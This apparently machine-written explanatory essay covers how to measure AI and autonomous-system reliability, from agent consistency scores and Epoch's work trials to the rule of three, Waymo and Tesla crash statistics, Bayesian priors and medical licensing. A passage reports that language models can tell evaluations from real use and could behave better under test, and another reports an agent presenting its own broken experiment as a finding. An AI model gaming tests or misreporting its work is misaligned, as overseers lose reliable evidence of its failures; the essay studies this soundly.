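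The training text can be used to estimate how often a new question will be about a fact the text doesn't contain. If one mention of a birthday were picked at random and deleted, the text would lose that birthday only if it was mentioned nowhere else. The share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person is therefore a good estimate of how often a new question, drawn from the same mix of people, will be about a birthday missing from the text. If the share is 20%, about one question in five will be of this kind. A model that answers all of these questions will get nearly all of them wrong, since a random date is right once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for models that have learned only to reproduce their training text. Such a model's error rate on these facts is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear once.

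More training text doesn't necessarily reduce that share. Some people appear more often in a larger collection, but it also adds new people who appear only once. The model will get more birthdays right, but it may still be wrong about as large a share of the people who come up.

A model that doesn't know a rare fact, such as a date, could say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer lost nine points, a model that was right with probability *p* would expect to score *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. A developer who trained and tested models with such penalties would reward them for admitting ignorance when they were less than 90% sure. Confident errors on rare facts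 therefore result from how developers train and score models as well as from gaps in the data, and a model that looks up the date avoids the problem.

### Five attempts at the same task

A single test shows whether a model succeeded once. It doesn't show whether the model would succeed again tomorrow, or if the user had phrased the request differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this. They took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided it into four parts:

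- *consistency*: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- *robustness*: whether it copes when the wording or the tools change
- *predictability*: whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong
- *safety*: how often it breaks the rules, and how much harm that does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

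Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off random word choice, so any remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the computers. They also gave the models five rewordings of each task, made a fifth of the calls to outside tools fail, and changed the format of dates and other data. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for broken rules.

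Their consistency score starts from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

The researchers calculate this for every task and take the average. With five attempts, only three scores are possible:

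| Successes in five attempts | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two scores 0.04 on that task. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while one that solves every task three times in five scores 0.04. A company could use the first agent for the 60 tasks and give the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second, which might fail at any task.

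The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching the same task. Most models handled failing tools well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the question was reworded the way a hurried person might type it.

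Other parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They were also better *calibrated*, which means that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. However, a user can't rely on calibration alone to decide which answers to check. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. On GAIA, newer models were hardly any better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

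The consistency score can fall while a model gets better. Suppose an older model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, which gives it a score of 1. A newer model always solves 80 and solves the other 20 four times in five. It is better on 50 tasks and worse on none, yet its score is only 0.87. A user would learn more from the share of tasks that each model solved on all five attempts, which rose from 50% to 80%. So models may be improving even when their consistency scores are flat, especially if they are moving from never solving a task to sometimes solving it. The score is also slightly too high, since an agent that succeeded exactly half the time would average 0.2 over five attempts.

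Rabanser and colleagues also point out that they used two sets of tasks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, and that the language model that judged rule-breaking can be wrong. Switching off the random choice of words may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it didn't include GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries. Because the study compared models by release date and accuracy, we can't tell from it how much of any change was due to more training data.

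### Whether enough capability would settle it

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own test, even in very capable models, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect agent would need no such test, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. But they say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep producing harder tasks.

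Under the consistency formula, an agent's score can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is its accuracy over all tasks, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. At 60% accuracy, this minimum is 0.04, which guarantees practically nothing. At 80% it is 0.36. At 98%, which was Astra's accuracy on the physics problems, it is 0.92, so the objection is nearly right for that kind of problem, at least about consistency.

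But accuracy on the original wording doesn't limit how much worse an agent does when the wording changes, or how much damage its remaining failures cause. An airline agent that handled 1,000 refunds a day with 98% accuracy would get 20 wrong, and the harm would depend heavily on whether it refunded a few dollars too much or cancelled someone's flight. Using the objection to defend trust in a new task also requires knowing that accuracy on that task is near 98%, and nobody has measured it.

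How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the tools were still fairly unreliable, because programmers read each suggestion before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant in such a job, but it would be unacceptable in one where its output takes effect immediately.

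### Equal scores and unequal work

Two models can also have nearly the same general score but differ widely at a particular job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single capability index. It has also tested models on its own employees' work.

In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then marked the results by the standards they apply to one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

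The work scored 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had handed it in. The parts Astra missed tended to be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, it limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Astra had solved physics problems that would take an expert a day, but in those problems someone else had already decided what to calculate.

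Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. A manager comparing their index scores would have had no reason to expect such a large gap.

A single index can conceal such differences because it averages over many kinds of task. In the previous generation, for example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the higher overall score and a record score in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. However, Epoch's work is only one more kind of task, and a small office's house style is a specific standard to be marked on. If the November round was about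 as small as the October one, chance may also explain part of the 17 points.

The results also understate what the models can do, because the average leaves out a task that Fable 5.1 usually passes. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because the model produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional did, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of them than their predecessors. This evidence suggests that newer models are more likely than older ones to succeed at unfamiliar work, though they are still not good enough for Epoch to hand over the job.

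### How people guess what a model can do

Most people who give a model a new task haven't seen any of these tests. They extrapolate from other things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these extrapolations the *human generalization function*. For example, someone who sees a model answer a college physics question may expect it to do elementary mathematics but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

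To measure this, the researchers surveyed people online. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logical puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. The program's success shows that people extrapolate in fairly regular ways.

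Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a better model can serve people worse. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A person who tries the first model soon sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. A person who sees the second handle multivariable calculus will naturally assume that it can do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and will use it for all three, including the one it can't do.

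Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model answers 100 questions and gets them all right. The second answers 300 and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100*c*. The second therefore scores higher only when *c* is less than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. The second model is better for a student who can check the answers in the back of the book, but an engineer calculating the load on a bridge should prefer the first.

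The real models showed a similar pattern. Larger models did better on the questions people would give them when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones. After a short exchange, people became overconfident about the largest models. A small model's obvious early mistake alerts its user to be careful, whereas a large model may answer the first few questions so well that the user stops being careful.

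The survey participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model after seeing one answer. The researchers used a statistical model of these judgements to work out which questions people would delegate, but did not watch anyone delegate real work. Since then, people may have learned better habits from several years of using chatbots, and a newer model may have fewer gaps like the one in the calculus example. But the risk is greatest when a model has done well on everything its user has tried, because the user is then most tempted to trust it based on its experience.

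The problem in the calculus example is that people judge difficulty by what is hard for people. A more careful method is to measure what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for rating questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge they demand. A model's results on rated questions show its abilities, for instance that it usually succeeds up to a certain level of reasoning and fails above it. The researchers then compare these abilities with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

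In a test of 15 language models on 63 tasks, the predictions held up well even for tasks and benchmarks that were not used to build the predictor. Someone with an untested task could therefore get a reasonable forecast by rating a sample of it on the same scales. The forecast would still miss any difficulty that the scales leave out, such as an odd file format or a misleading clue in a scan. It also covers only success on single questions, so it would not predict whether an agent mistakes a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery.

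## How much testing does it take to know that a system is reliable?

Anyone who forecasts how a model will do on an untested task can check the forecast by running the model on that task, but must decide how many runs are enough.

Training changes a system, whereas people test it to learn how well it works. Ten million extra training scans may make a tumour detector much better, but they don't give the buyer a figure for how often it fails. If a hospital tests the detector on 300 of its own scans, it learns roughly how high the failure rate could be there, although the test doesn't improve the detector.

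### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and the result of one case has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

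For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a failure rate of 1% would succeed 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

The result is only an upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could be 0.9% or one in a million. Supporting a rate below 1% takes more cases if some of them fail, about 470 with one failure and about 630 with two. If the developer fixes the fault behind a failure, the system has changed, so strictly the count starts again.

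Many everyday uses need a manageable number of tests. An airline that wants its refund agent to get fewer than one request in 100 wrong needs to test it on a few hundred past requests with known answers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Much more testing is needed when a failure could kill people. For software such as aircraft controls, engineers have traditionally wanted failure rates as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

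*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli at NASA, examines an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but more than half the time, a test designed around a single failure would pass a system ten times worse than required. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, showing that if we know nothing else about a system that has run for *t* hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of surviving another *t* hours.

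Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could get round the problem by removing bugs one at a time, recording how the failure rate falls and extrapolating the trend. For six programs with such records, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend had continued perfectly.

Another idea is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates to get a tiny probability that all of them fail at once. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Voting among AI models may have the same weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents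 built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

Fast testing helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that even their strict requirement would take about 1.3 years to check if a program received one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second. A tool that reads scans is a little like this, since it may process a scan in a second and then sit idle until the next patient. But testers need the right answer for every test case, and no hospital has a billion scans with confirmed diagnoses.

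Their argument applies to failure rates below about one per 10 million hours, so it is no reason to stop measuring the reliability of more ordinary systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

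### How far a self-driving car has to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the policy research organisation RAND applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. The researchers calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

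Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious events are more common, so they need far fewer miles:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 cases | 300 cases |
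| No more reported crashes than human drivers (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million miles |
| No more reported injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| No more deaths than human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have grown much larger since then. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026, going by the company's mileage figures. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half. But these cars were already in public service, so the evidence came too late to justify releasing them.

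### When training experience should count

People have to make decisions about a system before they have millions of test results, and it would be odd to ignore what else they know about it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the results they do have. They start with an estimate, called the *prior*, based on what they knew before testing, and adjust it as the results come in.

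Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic tool with a great deal of training experience. Staff decide that this experience is worth as much as 50 test cases with a 1% failure rate, or half a failure in 50 cases. They can then add the real results to these imaginary ones:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{0.5 + \text{failures observed}}{50 + \text{cases tested}}$$

If the tool fails 12 times in 200 tests, the estimate is 12.5/250, or 5%. The tests alone would have given 6%, so the prior hardly matters. If the staff run only 10 tests and see no failures, the estimate is 0.5/60, or about 0.8%, but nearly all of that estimate comes from the prior. Ten tests without a failure would, on their own, leave any failure rate up to about 26% plausible.

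A more sceptical colleague might think the training experience worth only 10 cases with a 10% failure rate. The two priors lead to these estimates:

| Test results | Prior of 50 cases at 1% | Prior of 10 cases at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 1% | 10% |
| 10 tests, no failures | 0.8% | 5% |
| 200 tests, 12 failures | 5% | 6.2% |
| 300 tests, no failures | 0.14% | 0.32% |

After 10 tests, one colleague's estimate is six times the other's, but after 200 they nearly agree and could stop arguing about the training data. Training experience therefore influences a decision most when people have tested the system least, which makes the size of the prior important.

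The number of training examples doesn't show how many test cases a prior should count for. If the staff treated 600,000 training scans as 600,000 test cases with a 1% failure rate, their estimate would still be 1.0% after 12 failures in 200 tests. But if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 12 or more failures would be about one in a million, so those results should make the staff doubt their prior.

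A better basis is how similar tools have done when hospitals first used them. If *m* is the average of their failure rates in new settings and *v* is the variance of those rates, the prior is worth about

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1 \text{ cases}$$

The prior in the example is worth 50 cases because the rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If they averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the prior would be worth only 17 cases at 3%. The more unpredictably tools have behaved in new places, the less anyone should assume about the next one. Epic's medical models held up unevenly in outside tests, which is a reason for caution. Training data from many hospitals could justify a prior worth more cases if tools trained on such data have held up more consistently.

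Averages can also hide a rare disaster. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor points out that most types of large airliner turned out to have low accident rates. It is hard to tell, before a new type enters service, whether it is one of the few that will kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

Suppose 95% of similar tools fail in 0.5% of cases and the other 5% fail in 10.5%, so the average failure rate is still 1%. Ten clean tests reduce the chance that the hospital has bought one of the bad tools from 5% to about 1.8%, and 50 clean tests reduce it to less than 0.03%. So even a fairly short test can be very useful for catching the occasional very bad system.

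### Training miles and driverless miles

Self-driving cars are a good case for comparing training experience with an operating record, because companies count both in miles. When Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software steers the car while the driver watches and takes over if necessary. Miles driven this way can supply a huge variety of training examples, but they are a poor operating record for a driverless car because they leave out every crash that the driver prevented.

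Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company's AI chief made in July. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without a notable incident puts the rate of such incidents below about 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in four cities where Waymo operates have about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would drive 380,000 miles without such a crash about one time in five. If "notable" means roughly the same as "police-reported", Tesla's cars could have been much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

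*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September. That month Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, into service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months. This is probably less bad than it sounds. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's own mileage.

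On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. A reader who wants to apply the rule of three therefore doesn't know what number of miles to use for *n*.

Tesla also advertises that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, disputes this, arguing that crashes have been rising faster than miles. Between January and September 2026, crashes in which airbags went off rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it, compared with a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share of miles driven off the highway grew from 36% to 42%. City driving is harder, so this shift could explain some of an overall increase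 in the crash rate even if the software hasn't become worse. The shift can't explain the increase in highway crashes, but an increase in highway miles could.

Outsiders often can't check such explanations. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them. Even without redactions, records of crashes with a supervising driver reflect the performance of both the software and the driver.

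### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo has by far the larger driverless record, with over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. According to the Waymo analysis, which covers five metropolitan areas, the company's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

These percentages are based on enough events to be convincing. The more detailed Waymo safety data, which runs to March, suggests about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 50. Even if Waymo was lucky and the expected number was nine, near the top of the 95% range, that would still be a reduction of more than 80%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has driven almost exactly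 the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is only enough if nobody dies.

An independent study supports the main claim. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) comes from a research institute that US insurers fund. It looked only at crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer for Waymo. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) breaks the result down by city, and the differences from Waymo's own figures are interesting:

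| City | Injury crashes to March 2026, from Waymo | Police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, from Claims Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 72% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 62% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 79% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

The two columns measure different things: most minor crashes hurt nobody, so they count only in the IIHS column. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards for unreported crashes and for how much of its driving is in riskier parts of each city. These choices are defensible, but the estimated benefit in the same city can be 90% or 35% depending on them.

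Raw failure counts are a poor measure of reliability because they tend to rise as a system is used more. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

Critics raise some fair points about the comparison. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's figures exclude freeways. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. That is a good answer to the objection about empty cars,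 but the results are still evidence only about the kinds of road on which Waymo collected them.

### After an update or in a new city

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the trials, but a software update may change it. Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that engineers should then retest whatever the change affects. The old record can still serve as a prior for the new version, but its weight should depend on how much earlier updates changed the failure rate.

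Updates don't always do what their developers intend. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some of Waymo's faults persisted after a software fix. Waymo's safety figures pool all the versions it has used, so a bad update last month would hardly affect them. The company accepts that pooled figures can't show whether a new release is safe, and says it uses a separate safety process to approve each one.

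A new city raises the same problem. A system's *operational design domain* is what engineers call the stated range of conditions in which it is meant, and has been shown, to work. For a robotaxi, this includes the roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's cars had 62% to 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five areas, which is good evidence that they will also do well in a similar sixth area. But Waymo says that none of the cities in its data has significant snow. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driving without a human specialist in places including Tampa and Denver. The existing record is much better evidence of how the cars will do in Tampa than of how they will do in Denver in winter.

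### What a clean test can miss

Even a large test can mislead, partly because its result applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 300 scans include nine from children and the tool reads all 300 correctly, its overall failure rate is probably below 1%. But its failure rate on children's scans could plausibly be as high as about 28%, because the test included only nine of them. A hospital that treats many children needs a separate test on children's scans.

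Failures also come in clusters, which breaks the assumption that one case has no influence on the next. Pan and colleagues re-analysed California records of 479 occasions when test cars left self-driving mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as counts of independent events would have. An analysis that assumed independence would have shown Waymo improving by about 2% a month, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the improvement from no change.

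Test questions can also leak into the training data. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, models must fix real bugs in public software projects. The projects and their fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training text. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions. Leaks alone can inflate a score considerably. A model that has memorised the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and can solve half of the rest will score 70%, but it will solve only half of new questions.

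Tests are less informative if the system can recognise them and behave differently. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, because tests often look different from ordinary requests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, which is now old, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

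A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, more testing may not reveal how often it fails in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will observe a failure rate of about 2%. If they run 100 times as many tests, they will measure that 2% much more precisely but get no closer to the 10%.

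### Fresh tests and gradual release

Testers can reduce these problems by writing new questions and keeping them private, as the physicists did with their unpublished calculations. They can also build tests from real requests, so that a model has less to recognise. An ordinary sample may miss some rare situations, and Pan and colleagues recommend seeking them out, for instance by feeding an agent corrupted data or making its tools fail. The failure rate in such a test will be higher than in normal use, so testers should report it separately.

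Real use provides evidence that no test can, and developers can collect it gradually. If a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the next *n* cases should bring at most about three failures on average. A company could therefore start with 300 checked cases and double the total at each stage, as long as the system doesn't fail and conditions stay the same. After ten doublings without a failure, it would have about 307,000 cases and an upper limit of roughly one failure in 100,000. Waymo also expands in stages. It begins with a specialist in the car, then carries only its own employees, and later opens the service to the public.

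Supporters of early release add that waiting does harm too. Waymo cites RAND simulations in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for releasing cars already known to be slightly safer, but it can't establish that a particular car is safer, which is usually what people dispute before release.

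A gradual release only works if someone is watching for failures. Pan and colleagues want operators to record how often people override the system, how serious each incident was, and how much the system was used, since an incident rate can't be calculated without the amount of use. Some failures also take a long time to appear. An airline will hear about a wrong refund within days, but a hospital may not learn for two years that its software missed a tumour, and by then the software could have moved through several stages of release with its failures still undiscovered.

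For a system that could do irreversible harm, even three failures may be too many. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting what such a system can do by giving it permissions it can't change and requiring a person to confirm any consequential action. The operator then needs to show that these controls work, which may be easier than testing everything the system might do without them.

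## How does medicine weigh experience against demonstrated performance?

Doctors also gain independence gradually. In the United States, medical students pass written exams, then treat patients under the supervision of senior doctors for years before working alone. Both exam results and supervised experience are required, and regulators are now considering a similar combination for some medical AI.

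### How doctors earn independence

A doctor in the US needs a licence from a state medical board. Doctors with an MD degree have to pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The first covers basic science, the second covers clinical knowledge, and the third tests whether a doctor can manage patients without supervision, partly through simulated cases on a computer. State boards also require at least a year of supervised hospital work, called *residency*, and some require two or three. Most doctors stay in residency for three to seven years, until they qualify in a specialty.

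Experience is therefore compulsory, however well someone does in the exams, but residents must also perform well. Senior doctors watch, correct and grade them, and a programme can hold back or dismiss a resident who isn't good enough.

A general surgery resident has to take part in at least 850 major operations, 200 of them in the final year, with separate minimums for particular kinds of operation. The programme's director also has to vouch for the resident, and the American Board of Surgery certifies only those who then pass a written and an oral exam. The minimums ensure that every resident has had a reasonable number of chances to learn.

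Case counts are a poor measure of what a resident did in each case. Two residents can each log 50 colonoscopies when one did nearly all the work and the other handed over the instrument at every difficult bend. In *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* (2017), George, Bohnen and colleagues collected about 10,000 ratings from surgeons who had just operated with residents in 14 programmes. For the most common operations, surgeons judged residents ready to operate alone in 12% of first-year ratings and 77% of final-year ratings. Practice and teaching therefore helped a great deal, but surgeons still judged residents not ready in nearly a quarter of final-year ratings, when most residents had almost finished their required cases.

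Findings like these explain the move towards competency-based assessment. In 1999 the body that accredits US residency programmes adopted six general competencies, including medical knowledge, communication and professionalism, and later described the levels a resident should reach in each. Since 2023 the American Board of Surgery has also had programmes assess residents on specific jobs, such as treating a patient with gallbladder disease. After a case, the supervisor records how much help the resident needed. The board still requires the 850 operations, which makes sense because a supervisor can't judge a resident on operations the resident never did.

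The checks get weaker once a doctor has qualified. Most states require doctors to complete hours of continuing education to renew a licence, which measures time spent. Specialty boards ask for more. Internists, for example, can either take an exam every ten years or answer questions every few months. These tests are a sensible response to the evidence that older doctors' knowledge goes out of date, but they don't show how doctors treat their patients.

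A US licence is also broad. In principle, a licensed psychiatrist could take out an appendix. Hospitals prevent this by requiring doctors to have *privileges*, which are permissions to do particular procedures. A surgeon with 2,000 conventional operations who wants to use a surgical robot typically has to train on it, then do the first few operations while an experienced colleague watches. The 2,000 operations are a good reason to accept the surgeon for training and probably shorten it, but the hospital still checks the new skill before letting the surgeon work alone.

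### What the FDA asks about training data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software that diagnoses or treats patients. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what companies should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI.

The FDA wants a company to report which hospitals its training data came from and when, how large each data set is, what its limitations are, how the company cleaned it, and who wrote the labels. If doctors supplied the right answers, the company should report how many there were, what qualifications they had and how much they disagreed. If the company started from a model someone else had trained, it should identify that model's training data too.

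The FDA accepts that performance depends on the quantity, quality and diversity of training data. But the size of the data set is one item in a long list, and most of the list is meant to help reviewers find problems. The agency warns about shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that appears beside every melanoma in a set of skin photographs. Testing won't reveal this problem if the test photographs have the same rulers.

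For this reason, the FDA puts several conditions on the test data:

- The company should keep the data away from the people who develop the model.
- It should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests at least three in different parts of the US.
- It should represent the patients on whom doctors will use the device. A company that tests on foreign patients should explain how they and their care compare with those in the US.
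- The company should fix the criteria for success in advance and justify the number of cases.
- It should report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and type of equipment, with the uncertainty in each figure.

For software that helps a doctor read scans, the main evidence usually comes from a *reader study*, which compares how well doctors do with and without the software. A model that beats doctors on its own could still fail such a study, for instance if doctors ignore its correct warnings and follow its false ones.

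The FDA's draft guidance also covers rare diseases, the case Hinton raises. A training set may include only a few patients with a rare form of a condition, and the FDA suggests stating this in the product's labelling so that users can be careful when the model proposes that diagnosis. The number of training examples is useful here as a warning, because a doctor who knows that the model learned from six such patients will want a second test before starting treatment.

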